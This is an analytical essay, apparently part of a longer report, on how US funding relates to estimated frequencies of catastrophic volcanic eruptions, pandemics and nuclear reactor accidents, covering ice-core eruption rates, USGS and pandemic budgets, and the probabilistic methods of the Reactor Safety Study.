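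Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, counted sulphate spikes in Antarctic ice. They used eruptions of known size to estimate how much sulphate to expect, and found 75 spikes that matched magnitude 7 or more. That is about one every 2,700 years, or a 4% chance per century. The true rate is probably higher, because an eruption in the far north may leave little trace in Antarctica. Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022), in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*, used cores from both Greenland and Antarctica.

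Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, two British researchers on volcanic risk, gave a much higher figure in Nature in 2022. Mani said in the University of Cambridge announcement of the article that ice cores suggest a one in six chance of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. That corresponds to one every 550 years.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used a database that includes 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. Older eruptions are more likely to be missing, because erosion has removed their traces or nobody has found them. To assess the gaps, the team plotted the running total of eruptions of each size against time. If volcanoes erupt at a steady rate and geologists find every eruption, the total rises in a straight line. The plotted totals instead rose slowly through the distant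 past and then more steeply as the records improved. The team judged by eye where the record became complete and ignored everything earlier, which for most sizes left roughly the last 2,000 years. They could then divide the number of eruptions by the number of years, as the river town did with its floods.

Geologists also seem to round many eruptions of, say, magnitude 6.7 up to 7, so a count of everything listed as 7 or more includes some smaller eruptions and makes the rate too high. Rougier and colleagues grouped magnitudes from 6.5 to 7.5, fitted a smooth curve through all the size groups and read the rate at magnitude 7 off the curve. They got one eruption every 1,200 years, with a 95% range of 680 to 2,100. That is a chance of about 8% per century (range 5% to 14%). Three of the earlier estimates they list put the interval at about 400 years, which would put the chance above 20%.

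The estimate for magnitude 8 changed more. The database held only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in 100,000 years, but the trend in the smaller sizes implied about three times as many, so the team concluded that geologists had probably missed several. They estimated one magnitude 8 eruption every 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000. A 2004 study had put the interval at 45,000 to 714,000 years, but it counted eruptions over 36 million years, long enough for many deposits to have eroded or been buried.

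The published rates for magnitude 7 eruptions differ about sevenfold, but a funder could still use them. Even at the lowest rate, such an eruption is four times as frequent as the impact of an asteroid wider than 140 metres. A magnitude 8 eruption is about 40 times as frequent as the impact of an asteroid wider than a kilometre, though nobody knows whether it would kill as many people.

The death toll is the weak part of the calculation, as it is for asteroids. But at one magnitude 7 eruption every 1,200 years, an average of 110,000 deaths per eruption would be enough to match the 91 deaths a year that the National Research Council estimated for asteroids in 2010. Tambora probably killed roughly that many people, and Cassidy pointed out in a University of Birmingham announcement that the world now has eight times as many people and over forty times as much trade as it did then.

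### What the United States spends

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs the main American programme, the Volcano Hazards Program, which monitors volcanoes, assesses the danger and does some research. It received $37.5 million in each of 2025 and 2026, according to the USGS's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). NASA's planetary defence programme received almost eight times as much in 2024, though all but $41 million of that was for building a telescope.

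For 2027 the Trump administration requested $29.5 million for volcanoes, a cut of 21%. Most of the cut would fall on hazard assessments, which study what each volcano could do to the land around it. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee proposed $186 million for all USGS work on natural hazards, compared with a request of $136.5 million and a 2026 budget of $200 million.

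A comparison with earthquakes gives the legibility explanation some support. The USGS budget document puts the average cost of earthquake damage in the United States at $14.7 billion a year. For volcanoes, it gives a count of those that might erupt, about 170, but no expected loss. The earthquake programme received $94.9 million in 2026, two and a half times as much as the volcano programme. Even so, the administration proposed cutting the earthquake programme by 34%, a larger percentage than it proposed for the volcano programme. The House committee rejected that cut.

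In 2019 Congress also created a National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System and authorised $55 million for its first five years. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. The USGS spent about $162 million on volcanoes over those years and labelled about $48 million of it as early-warning work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hawaii's Active Volcanoes* (2025). The labelled amount appears to be about 87% of the authorised sum.

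Much of the early-warning spending was probably existing work under a new name. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning System* (2022) reported that the USGS counted $13.5 million of its $30.3 million volcano budget as early-warning activity in 2021, but that Congress provided money to begin the system only in 2022. Congress provided $2.2 million that year, plus $1.8 million for detecting mudflows at Mount Rainier. The law had said its funding should add to other hazard spending, not replace it.

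The system's advisory committee, NVEWSAC, wrote in its report for 2025 that monitoring gaps remained at some of the most threatening volcanoes. Congress had still appropriated nothing for the system's 24-hour watch office or its grants programme for outside researchers. The grants programme is the part that most clearly counts as a research budget.

None of this money is aimed at eruptions that would disrupt the whole world. The system exists to protect US citizens, and the House Committee on Natural Resources' *House Report 119-291* (2025) describes its goal as giving people near a volcano time to evacuate. The USGS ranks volcanoes by 24 factors, including the number of people and the amount of property nearby. Kīlauea in Hawaii ranks first because of this approach: its lava destroys houses, but its eruptions usually rate 0 or 1 on an explosivity scale that runs to 8. The ranking is sensible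 for an agency protecting Americans from American volcanoes, but a list of volcanoes that could produce the next Tambora would be very different.

Cassidy and Mani wrote in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions* that there was no coordinated action or large-scale investment to prepare for globally disruptive eruptions. The USGS hazards budgets for 2025 and 2026 have no separate line for such eruptions. The agency's Volcano Disaster Assistance Program helps other countries with dangerous volcanoes, but it focuses on protecting people nearby.

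### No owner and no recent disaster

The lack of a recent catastrophic eruption in a rich country may explain why eruptions get little money, but it cannot explain why they get less than asteroids, which have no confirmed victims. Rich countries have also had eruptions. The US Volcano Hazards Program dates from 1980, the year Mount St Helens erupted in Washington State. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025) reports that after Kīlauea destroyed more than 700 homes in 2018, Congress provided $73.4 million to repair the monitoring network and build new observatory facilities. That is more than Congress authorised for five years of nationwide early warning.

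These shocks brought money for the kind of harm they had caused. After Kīlauea damaged an observatory, Congress paid for a new one. When an Icelandic volcano grounded flights across Europe in 2010, researchers and regulators improved ash forecasts and the rules for flying near ash. A magnitude 7 eruption would presumably lead to spending on crops and climate, but the last one was more than two centuries ago. Nautilus reported that Cassidy and Mani called the 2022 eruption in Tonga the volcanic equivalent of an asteroid's near miss. The volcano budget has since risen by about $4 million a year, but no programme for eruptions with global effects has followed.

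The lack of a responsible agency is a better explanation. Congress has made NASA responsible for finding large asteroids, wherever they might land. It has given no agency a comparable duty for eruptions abroad, although an eruption in Indonesia could ruin an American harvest. Responsibility is divided even for domestic volcanoes. NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency, estimated that its share of the early-warning system would cost $90.9 million over five years. *H.R. 3176* (2025), a bill to renew the system that the House passed in December 2025, would authorise $470,000 a year for NOAA's share.

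Political support follows the same boundaries. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the state with the most volcanoes, chairs the Senate subcommittee that handles the USGS budget and has kept the early-warning system funded, according to her office. Her renewal bill proposes $75 million over ten years. Voters in Alaska and Hawaii have good reason to want better monitoring of the volcanoes near them, but no state has a special interest in another eruption the size of Tambora's. The legibility explanation cannot account for this, because the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption is the same whichever department is in charge.

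Better estimates made little difference to funding either. The 2018 estimate of how often magnitude 8 eruptions occur was at least two and a half times the 2004 study's. The USGS volcano budget rose by about a quarter between 2021 and 2026, before adjusting for inflation, but it continued to fund the same domestic work.

### A rate without a remedy

Doubt that anything can be done is harder to dismiss, because a rate is of little use to a funder without a way to reduce the harm. Once astronomers know an asteroid's orbit, they can either rule out an impact or perhaps give engineers decades to push the asteroid aside. Geologists cannot rule out a quiet volcano, since it may still erupt in fifty years, and the warning may come only weeks or months ahead. That is enough time to evacuate a valley, but evacuation does not stop the volcano's sulphur from cooling the planet.

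Cassidy and Mani want research on countering the particles that eruptions leave in the atmosphere, and on manipulating magma underground. Mani said in *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice,' say experts* (2022) that affecting volcanoes may seem inconceivable, but so did deflecting asteroids until NASA set up its planetary defence office in 2016. The comparison makes affecting volcanoes look more feasible than it is, because engineers knew in principle how to deflect an asteroid long before 2016, and nobody has a comparable plan for a magma chamber.

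But Congress ordered the first asteroid survey 24 years before NASA moved an asteroid, so it didn't wait for a proven remedy. Volcanoes also have more promising remedies than controlling magma, such as better forecasts that could give governments time to plan for a bad harvest. Rougier and colleagues cite a 2015 assessment in which the benefits of a global volcano monitoring system were at least ten times its cost, even using the old, lower estimate of how often magnitude 8 eruptions occur. Any such ratio depends on how many deaths a warning would prevent, which is largely guesswork.

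The legibility explanation can accommodate this objection, since an agency that counts carefully would spend where the next dollar saves the most lives. But the deciding number would then be the share of deaths that research could prevent. Ice cores can't provide that number, so someone has to judge it, much as they would for a hazard with no historical record.

The rate still shows how pessimistic that judgement must be to justify spending nothing. If a magnitude 7 eruption today would kill a million people, one every 1,200 years would average 833 deaths a year. A new research programme as large as the USGS volcano programme would cost $37.5 million a year. If a life is worth $4 million to $8 million, the values Gerrard and Barber used, the programme would pay for itself by preventing between five and nine deaths a year, or about 1% of the average toll.

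## Pandemics: a long historical record and funding that rises after outbreaks

Unlike very large eruptions, pandemics have recent victims in rich countries and government agencies whose job is to protect people from them. They also have a written record going back centuries. The United States has spent far more on preparing for pandemics than on volcanoes or asteroids, but much less steadily. Congress has voted billions of dollars within months of alarming outbreaks but little between them, while the long-run rate of pandemics hardly changed.

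### From a list of epidemics to a rate

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600. They merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, so several European plague outbreaks count as one epidemic. They left out epidemics that had not ended, including HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19. They also left out everything after 1945, because vaccines and modern drugs may have cut those epidemics short. Of the 395 that remained, 182 have known death tolls, 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and only the dates are known for the other 105.

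The team measured an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population at the time. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people in three years, out of a little over 1.8 billion, so its intensity was nearly 6 deaths per thousand people a year (the team used 5.7). One curve fitted epidemics of very different diseases, across an almost ten-thousandfold range of intensity. At its upper end the curve is a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic exceeds a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71. The chance of exceeding an intensity ten times as high is therefore about a fifth as large.

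A yearly rate also depends on how many epidemics happen in a year. If one epidemic has probability P of staying below some intensity, the chance that at least one of n epidemics in a year exceeds it is 1 − Pⁿ. The team averaged this chance over 20-year periods. Their curve implies that about one epidemic in 285 reaches the intensity of the 1918 pandemic. Around 1918, such a pandemic could be expected every 91 years, which corresponds to about three epidemics a year. For 2000 to 2019, they put the interval at 400 years, which corresponds to about seven epidemics a decade.

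They gave a 95% range of 332 to 489 years for the current interval. The range allows for errors of up to 50% in the old death tolls but assumes the curve has the right shape, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Their best-known result is a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19, but it describes a worse pandemic than the one that happened. By the reported counts the team used, COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year, or 0.33 per thousand. The curve gives one pandemic of that intensity every 59 years. But quarantines and other restrictions had held the toll down, and modelling suggested that uncontrolled spread could have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. The team multiplied the worldwide intensity by eight and got an interval of 209 years. Over a lifetime, which they took as 100 years, the chance of at least one such pandemic is

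1 − (1 − 1/209)¹⁰⁰ = 0.38.

The same formula with 59 years gives 82% for a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 actually was. Marani and colleagues also considered new diseases emerging three times as often, as recent trends suggest they might, which would raise the 38% to 76%.

### The cost of an average year

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, calculated the expected deaths and losses per year from influenza pandemics. They used data on six influenza pandemics since the 1700s, which killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population. They also used an earlier model, built for insurers, that gave a pandemic on the scale of 1918 a 0.5% to 1% chance each year. The curve they fitted to these figures gave an expected toll of 720,000 deaths a year, almost 8,000 times the 91 that the National Research Council estimated for asteroids.

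Severe pandemics, like that of 1918, account for about 95% of the expected deaths, although several decades may pass without one. This share is based on an expected toll of 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones.

Fan and colleagues estimated the loss at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Most of this is the value they assigned to lives lost, using studies of how much people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Earlier studies that counted only lost income had found about $80 billion a year. The economists called their estimates relatively crude, partly because pandemics are rare, and acknowledged that putting a price on small changes in the risk of death is controversial.

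### Few events and a changing world

The two curves differ in how much the most intense epidemics add to the average toll, which matters a great deal to a funder. In Marani and colleagues' curve, each tenfold step up in intensity adds about twice as much to the average as the step below it, so the average would have no upper limit if deaths were not capped by the size of the population. The tail falls faster in the curve that Fan and colleagues used, so each tenfold step adds about half as much as the one below. If the first curve is right, the expected toll depends mainly on pandemics worse than any in the record. The data cannot show which curve is right, because so few very large events have happened that adding or removing one would change the slope.

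Historical accounts conflict about which influenza outbreaks were true pandemics, so *Evidence for history-dependence of influenza pandemic emergence*, a 2017 study of pandemic timing, used three lists (strict, moderate and relaxed). Its conclusions depended partly on which list was used.

Medicine and travel have changed too. Antibiotics and intensive care would save many of the people who died in 1918, and aircraft can carry a virus between continents in a day. Marani and colleagues account for only part of this, because they use recent data for how often epidemics start but take the distribution of intensities entirely from epidemics before 1945. Their 400-year interval therefore describes pandemics that begin as often as they do now but are as deadly as they were before modern medicine.

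History contains almost no natural pandemics that killed hundreds of millions of people, and some analysts have argued that such pandemics must therefore be very rare and that artificial ones deserve more attention. This inference is weaker than it looks, because even a few centuries of records can miss a rare event, such as a large asteroid impact. A society that an epidemic destroyed was also less likely to leave a count of its dead. If the causes of pandemics are changing, the past four centuries are a poor guide to the next one. These problems make the probability more uncertain, and it could be higher or lower than the record suggests.

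Modellers try to fill the gap with simulation. According to the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, historical data suit frequent epidemics, but rare, very deadly ones have to be simulated from what scientists know about how viruses pass from animals to people and then spread. Ben Oppenheim of the risk-modelling company Metabiota told Devex, a news service on international development, that history alone can give odds for earthquakes but not for pandemics. Some simulations put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, a little above the 1.7% implied by an interval of 59 years. Estimates for the worst pandemics therefore rely partly on knowledge of mechanisms, as they do for large asteroids.

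### The 2005 influenza plan

A usable estimate of how often influenza pandemics occur existed before the United States made its first large plan for one. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, published in August 2005, assumed one pandemic every 33 years because there had been three in the previous century. Records of influenza went back much further. In *"Spanish Flu" and the Pandemic Imaginary*, Honigsbaum quotes a German disease geographer who thought in 1883 that influenza could be traced back as far as any epidemiological record went.

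The plan seems to have started in the summer of 2005, when President George W. Bush read an advance copy of John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, he gave the book to his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, and told her, "Look, this happens every 100 years." Townsend was busy with terrorism and the hurricane season and had doubts. Other officials did too, but they came round over the following months. Tom Bossert, who worked in the White House at the time, said that the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed had made unlikely disasters seem real.

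H5N1, a bird flu that had first killed people in Hong Kong in 1997, reappeared in late 2003, and by November 2005 it had infected more than 120 people and killed more than 60. In *Pandemic Influenza*, a briefing for Congress, Lister (2005) compared its severity to that of the 1918 strain. Because nearly all the victims had caught it from birds and it did not pass easily between people, H5N1 was a precursor, in the terms used for reactor or asteroid risk, rather than a pandemic.

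In *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, Bush (2005) argued almost entirely from particular outbreaks. He described the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968, then the SARS coronavirus, which killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and then H5N1. He gave no probability of another pandemic. He said that scientists could not tell when the next one would come or how severe it would be, and that there was no evidence one was imminent.

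He asked Congress for $7.1 billion. The largest item was $2.8 billion to speed up growing vaccine in cell cultures instead of hens' eggs, so that manufacturers could make enough for every American within six months. He wanted another $1.2 billion for vaccine against the current bird flu, $1 billion for antiviral drugs, $583 million for preparedness and $251 million to help other countries detect outbreaks. At most about 40% of the request was for research and development, and even the cell-culture money was partly for production.

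According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), Congress approved $3.8 billion in December 2005 and $2.3 billion in June 2006 but left out the $1.2 billion that Bush had wanted for 2008. The table shows the amounts that Congress set aside for pandemic influenza at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), plus the 2009 emergency money.

| Fiscal year | Pandemic flu money for HHS ($ million) | Recent events |
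|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 | H5N1 reappears in Asia |
| 2005 | 182 | H5N1 spreads in Asia; a factory failure halves US flu vaccine supplies |
| 2006 | 5,683 | H5N1 reaches Europe; Hurricane Katrina |
| 2007 | 100 | No new shock |
| 2009 | up to 7,650 | The H1N1 influenza pandemic |

The administration had asked for $100 million for 2004, $100 million for 2005 and, in February 2005, $120 million for 2006. Nine months later it asked for almost sixty times as much, though the frequency of past pandemics had not changed. A defender of the legibility explanation could reasonably reply that H5N1 had raised the chance of a pandemic in the next few years, which a long-run average would not show. The administration had already asked for an extra $150 million in July to buy drugs and vaccine against H5N1. But growing vaccine in eggs had been just as slow in 2003, and people could see that it was too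 slow without a sixtyfold rise in the probability of a pandemic.

Katrina, H5N1 and Barry's book all came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Former officials quoted in Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'* mentioned Katrina and the 2001 attacks as well as bird flu.

### The fall after 2006

The fall in 2007 looks steeper than it was. HHS had meant to use $2.3 billion of the 2006 total in 2007, and counting that money in 2007 gives about $3.4 billion for 2006 and $2.4 billion for 2007. But later attempts to increase funding failed. In May 2007 Bush vetoed an Iraq war funding bill that included $625 million for pandemic influenza. The administration had objected to paying for this as emergency spending, and Congress left it out of the replacement bill. In November Bush vetoed the regular health budget, which included $764 million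 for pandemic influenza.

Bossert's explanation was institutional. He said a lasting programme needs money every year, organisations that can outlive an administration and experienced leaders, and that a change of president can disrupt all three. The record of past pandemics could not provide any of these.

The 2005 plan was first tested in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus emerged. Congress approved $7.65 billion that June, after the virus had begun spreading and the White House and health groups had lobbied for more money. House and Senate bills had proposed less than a third of that, according to *Congress approves $7.65 billion for pandemic flu response* (2009), a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Much of the money was for responding to the outbreak, including paying for vaccine, and most of it was a contingency fund.

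The earlier investment in vaccines had mixed results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*. Manufacturers had more capacity than a few years before, and the government ordered enough vaccine for 250 million doses. However, manufacturers still grew the vaccine in eggs, and research that began after the previous outbreak, four years earlier, was not ready. Officials had expected 45 million to 52 million doses by mid-October, but only 11.4 million doses of the injectable vaccine had arrived.

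### COVID-19 and the $65 billion plan

Congress provided far larger sums in response to COVID-19, totalling trillions of dollars in 2020 and 2021. Most of the money was relief for households, businesses and hospitals, not research. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, had more than $10 billion, which paid for factories and advance purchases of doses as well as clinical trials.

Funding to prevent another pandemic is a better test. In August 2021, President Biden's science adviser warned in *The Washington Post* that societies suffer "collective amnesia" after a health emergency and fail to prepare for the next (Lander, 2021). A month later, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. It compared the effort to the Apollo programme and asked Congress for $15 billion to begin (Buntz, 2021).

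Congress was then writing a large social spending bill, the Build Back Better Act. Its first version had $51.8 billion for public health infrastructure and pandemic preparedness together, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). By early November Democratic leaders had halved the bill, and it contained about $3 billion for pandemic preparedness and $550 billion for climate, according to Fox News' *Biden's Build Back Better plan calls for 185 times more spending*. The $51.8 billion also covered public health infrastructure, so the cut to preparedness was smaller than the two figures suggest. The bill never passed the Senate, so the $3 billion was lost too. The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* had reported one campaigner's fear that the White House plan would be "a smart unfunded mandate" without money.

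In this first failure, preparedness funding had to compete with programmes that had larger constituencies, in a bill whose sponsors needed to save money. Forgetting cannot explain the failure, because COVID-19 was still killing large numbers of Americans while the bill shrank.

Forgetting may explain more of what came later. In March 2022 the White House (2022) asked for $88.2 billion over five years. For fiscal 2024 it asked for $20 billion over five years, according to the medical news site Healio (2024). In March 2024 Axios (2024) observed that most of the country and much of Congress had moved on. That month's spending bill gave an extra $65 million to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which works with companies on vaccines and treatments, $15 million more to the national stockpile and $10 million more to supply chains. These increases total $90 million,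 about 0.5% of the $17.6 billion a year that the White House had sought in 2022, and the same bill made cuts elsewhere.

### Priorities in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration then began to dismantle parts of what remained. In June 2025 officials idled the White House pandemic office, which had opened two years earlier. In August HHS cancelled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. Manufacturers can design these vaccines soon after learning a virus's genetic sequence and make them without eggs, so the technology offered a way to achieve the rapid production Bush had wanted. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, a criticism of the technology rather than a judgment about the likelihood of another pandemic.

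A more explicit argument about risk came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main federal funder of research on infections. For about 25 years it had divided its strategy into HIV, biodefence with pandemic preparedness, and everything else. In *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026) replaced these with two priorities, the infections that most affect Americans now and research on immunology and allergy. Jeffery Taubenberger leads the institute, and Jay Bhattacharya directs its parent, the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The three wrote that nobody can accurately predict future pandemics, and that the best preparation is to treat common infections better, since these kill or sicken tens of thousands of Americans a year. They also wrote that the institute's work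 had not prevented COVID-19 or spared the country a high death toll.

This is close to the legibility explanation, because it favours deaths that are easy to count. But it confuses predicting a pandemic with estimating how often pandemics happen. An insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing which house will burn down next year. The yearly burden of common infections should be compared with the expected yearly toll of pandemics. Fan and colleagues estimate that toll at 28,000 deaths for all high-income countries, of which the American share by population would be about 7,500. If a pandemic that kills a million Americans happens every 59 years, the American average is about 17,000 deaths a year. Neither figure proves that the institute chose wrongly, since common infections may kill as many people and offer quicker results. But a toll in the thousands is too large to leave out because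 pandemics are unpredictable.

The change threatens a large research budget. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion went to dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases and other threats, including radiation and chemicals, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. That is around $2.2 billion a year, about seven times what NASA spent on planetary defence in 2024, for a hazard with thousands of times as many expected deaths. Much of this funding grew out of the response to the 2001 anthrax letters, so the historical record of natural pandemics does not explain all of it.

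The U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, posted in September 2026, arranges for NIH to transfer funds to the department's chemical and biological defence office, which would pay for research on treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment. The agreement covers pandemic influenza and emerging diseases as well as weapons, and it cites a law that lets NIH study virus families with pandemic potential. Members of Congress objected to the transfer, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*. If the transfer goes ahead, research on natural pandemics will depend partly on a military office that focuses mainly on deliberate attacks.

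NIH also awarded 7,400 fewer grants across all diseases in fiscal 2026 than in the year before, according to CIDRAP's *NIH sees 7,400 fewer grants during fiscal year 2026*, though the agency put $1.9 billion into programmes that it funded for several years at once.

Congressional leaders supported more money for international programmes than the administration had proposed. Health Policy Watch reported that a $9.4 billion global health bill they agreed on in 2026 set aside $615.6 million for global health security. The recipients include the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for vaccine development. The $615.6 million is less than a tenth of what Bush requested in 2005, before adjusting for inflation.

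### A precedent and a rate

Pandemic budgets did not track the estimated rate of pandemics. Bush's list of three influenza pandemics implies an average of one every 35 years from 1901 to 2005. Adding the 2009 pandemic and COVID-19 makes five in the 120 years to 2020, or one every 24 years. The estimated rate thus rose by less than half in fifteen years, while HHS's funds designated for pandemic influenza rose thirtyfold in a single year.

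A burst of spending after an outbreak can still be sensible. A government needs to build a vaccine factory only once, and the best time to ask for the money may be when legislators are paying attention. That would justify an official in asking then, but the timing of the funding would still depend on legislators' attention.

Bush gave Townsend a rate, "every 100 years", but he got it from Barry's book, which told the story of 1918 in particular American cities. That kind of detail suggests what to buy. Bush's speech mentions syringes, hospital beds, masks and respirators, which an estimate of expected deaths would not bring to mind. A remembered precedent can therefore help justify a budget in a way that a rate cannot, because it shows officials a particular failure they could prevent.

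How well people remember an event depends on more than its death toll. *A Global Perspective*, a 2015 essay on the history of disease, argues that SARS was the model for pandemic control over the next decade, although AIDS had killed vastly more people. Planners who weighted past epidemics by deaths would have looked to AIDS instead. SARS struck suddenly and ended within months, while AIDS unfolded slowly.

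Precedents can also work against preparation. In 1976 US officials vaccinated people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing illness, and the episode badly damaged the credibility of public health officials. More recently, Lander and the Biden White House cited COVID-19 as a reason to spend tens of billions on preparedness, while the current leaders of NIAID cited it as evidence that decades of such spending had not worked. The estimated chance of another such outbreak had not changed between the two arguments.

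## Nuclear reactor accidents: a risk estimate built without a disaster record

When the United States set out to create a nuclear power industry in the 1950s, it had no commercial reactors and so no record of accidents at them, whereas influenza planners could point to the 1918 pandemic. Yet by the mid-1960s the federal government was spending more than $30 million a year on reactor safety research, about a decade before it published a calculated estimate of how often a reactor might melt down.

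### Insurance without loss experience

Insurers calculate premiums from past losses, and reactors had none. Private companies would offer about $60 million of cover per plant, which was a very large sum at the time but much less than a bad accident might cost. Electricity companies hesitated to build reactors if one disaster could bankrupt them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran both nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power, struggled to design an insurance scheme because a catastrophe seemed so remote that nobody could calculate its probability or extent. The Price-Anderson Act, which became law in September 1957, avoided this problem without solving it. The government promised to pay up to $500 million in claims beyond the private cover, and the law capped liability for one accident at the combined $560 million.

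While Congress was considering the bill, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) answered in 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. In its worst case, a reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building (the sealed structure around the reactor) failed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, puts the toll in that case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the liability cap. Wellock is the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975.

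The study gave much less information about probability. Experts consulted by the AEC gave subjective estimates of the yearly chance of such an accident at one reactor, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The agency called the chance exceedingly low but admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" exactly how low. Critics of nuclear power naturally preferred to quote the projected deaths. Time magazine later judged that the example had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument.

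In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown, so the worst-case estimate rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. A contractor could conclude from the short operating record only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In a country with 1,000 reactors, that limit allowed for two major accidents a year. Another method, which combined judgement with failure data, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

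### Building an estimate from parts

By 1972 a senator, environmental groups and other agencies were pressing the AEC to say how likely a disaster was. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to find out. His team of about 60 people spent three years and $4 million on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975).

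US reactors of the type studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a core melting. That record was too short to show how often a rare accident happens, so Rasmussen's team needed to estimate the risk from the mechanisms that could cause one.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms continue to decay. The fuel melts if nothing carries that heat away, so the team had to find the ways cooling could fail. They used event trees, which start with one failure and follow what might happen next, and fault trees, which start with a failed system and work back to its possible causes. Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962 for the US missile programme.

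Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The event tree then branches according to whether emergency cooling works. If it fails, the core melts. The plant has two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core alone, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. In the fault tree, emergency cooling fails only if both pumps do, so the analyst multiplies their failure rates:

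0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one failure in 10,000 attempts.

Multiplying along the branch of the event tree gives the yearly chance of a melted core:

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

If a reactor core has a one in 10 million chance of melting each year, and the containment building leaks in one of every ten melts, the chance of a release is one in 100 million a year. Engineers can make this estimate without having seen a core melt, because pumps and valves fail often enough for them to measure the failure rates.

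The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose both draw power through the same cable, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. Emergency cooling now fails if the cable fails or both pumps do, so the chance of failure is about 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. That is eleven times the earlier figure, and it raises the yearly chance of a melted core to about one in 900,000. Adding a third pump would barely help, since it would depend on the same cable. An analyst who overlooked the cable would still get one in 10 million and could not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic.

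Engineers knew of real failures in shutdown equipment, including a single manufacturing defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Even so, the reactor manufacturer General Electric put the chance that one of its plants would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figure "nonsense".

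Rasmussen's team allowed for failures with a shared cause and for operators' mistakes. They estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. To estimate deaths, they combined possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways. They estimated that the most likely core melt would kill nobody. The worst accident they reported would kill 3,300 people soon after the release, and they put its chance at one in a billion per reactor-year.

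The core-melt figure surprised the AEC. Its officials had long assumed a chance of about one in a million, and Rasmussen had given them a similar rough estimate in 1973, before his team had done much of the fault-tree work. The draft of August 1974 put the chance at one in 17,000, almost 60 times higher. According to Wellock, the main contributors were small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, while regulators had focused on the sudden break of a large pipe.

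The public heard more about the study's comparison with meteorites. The summary put the yearly chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million, the same as the chance that a meteorite would kill 1,000 people in an American town. Neither event had ever happened, so both figures came from models. The comparison also counted only deaths soon after the accident. It left out later cancers, which the team estimated at about 170 a year for a few decades after a reactor accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year.

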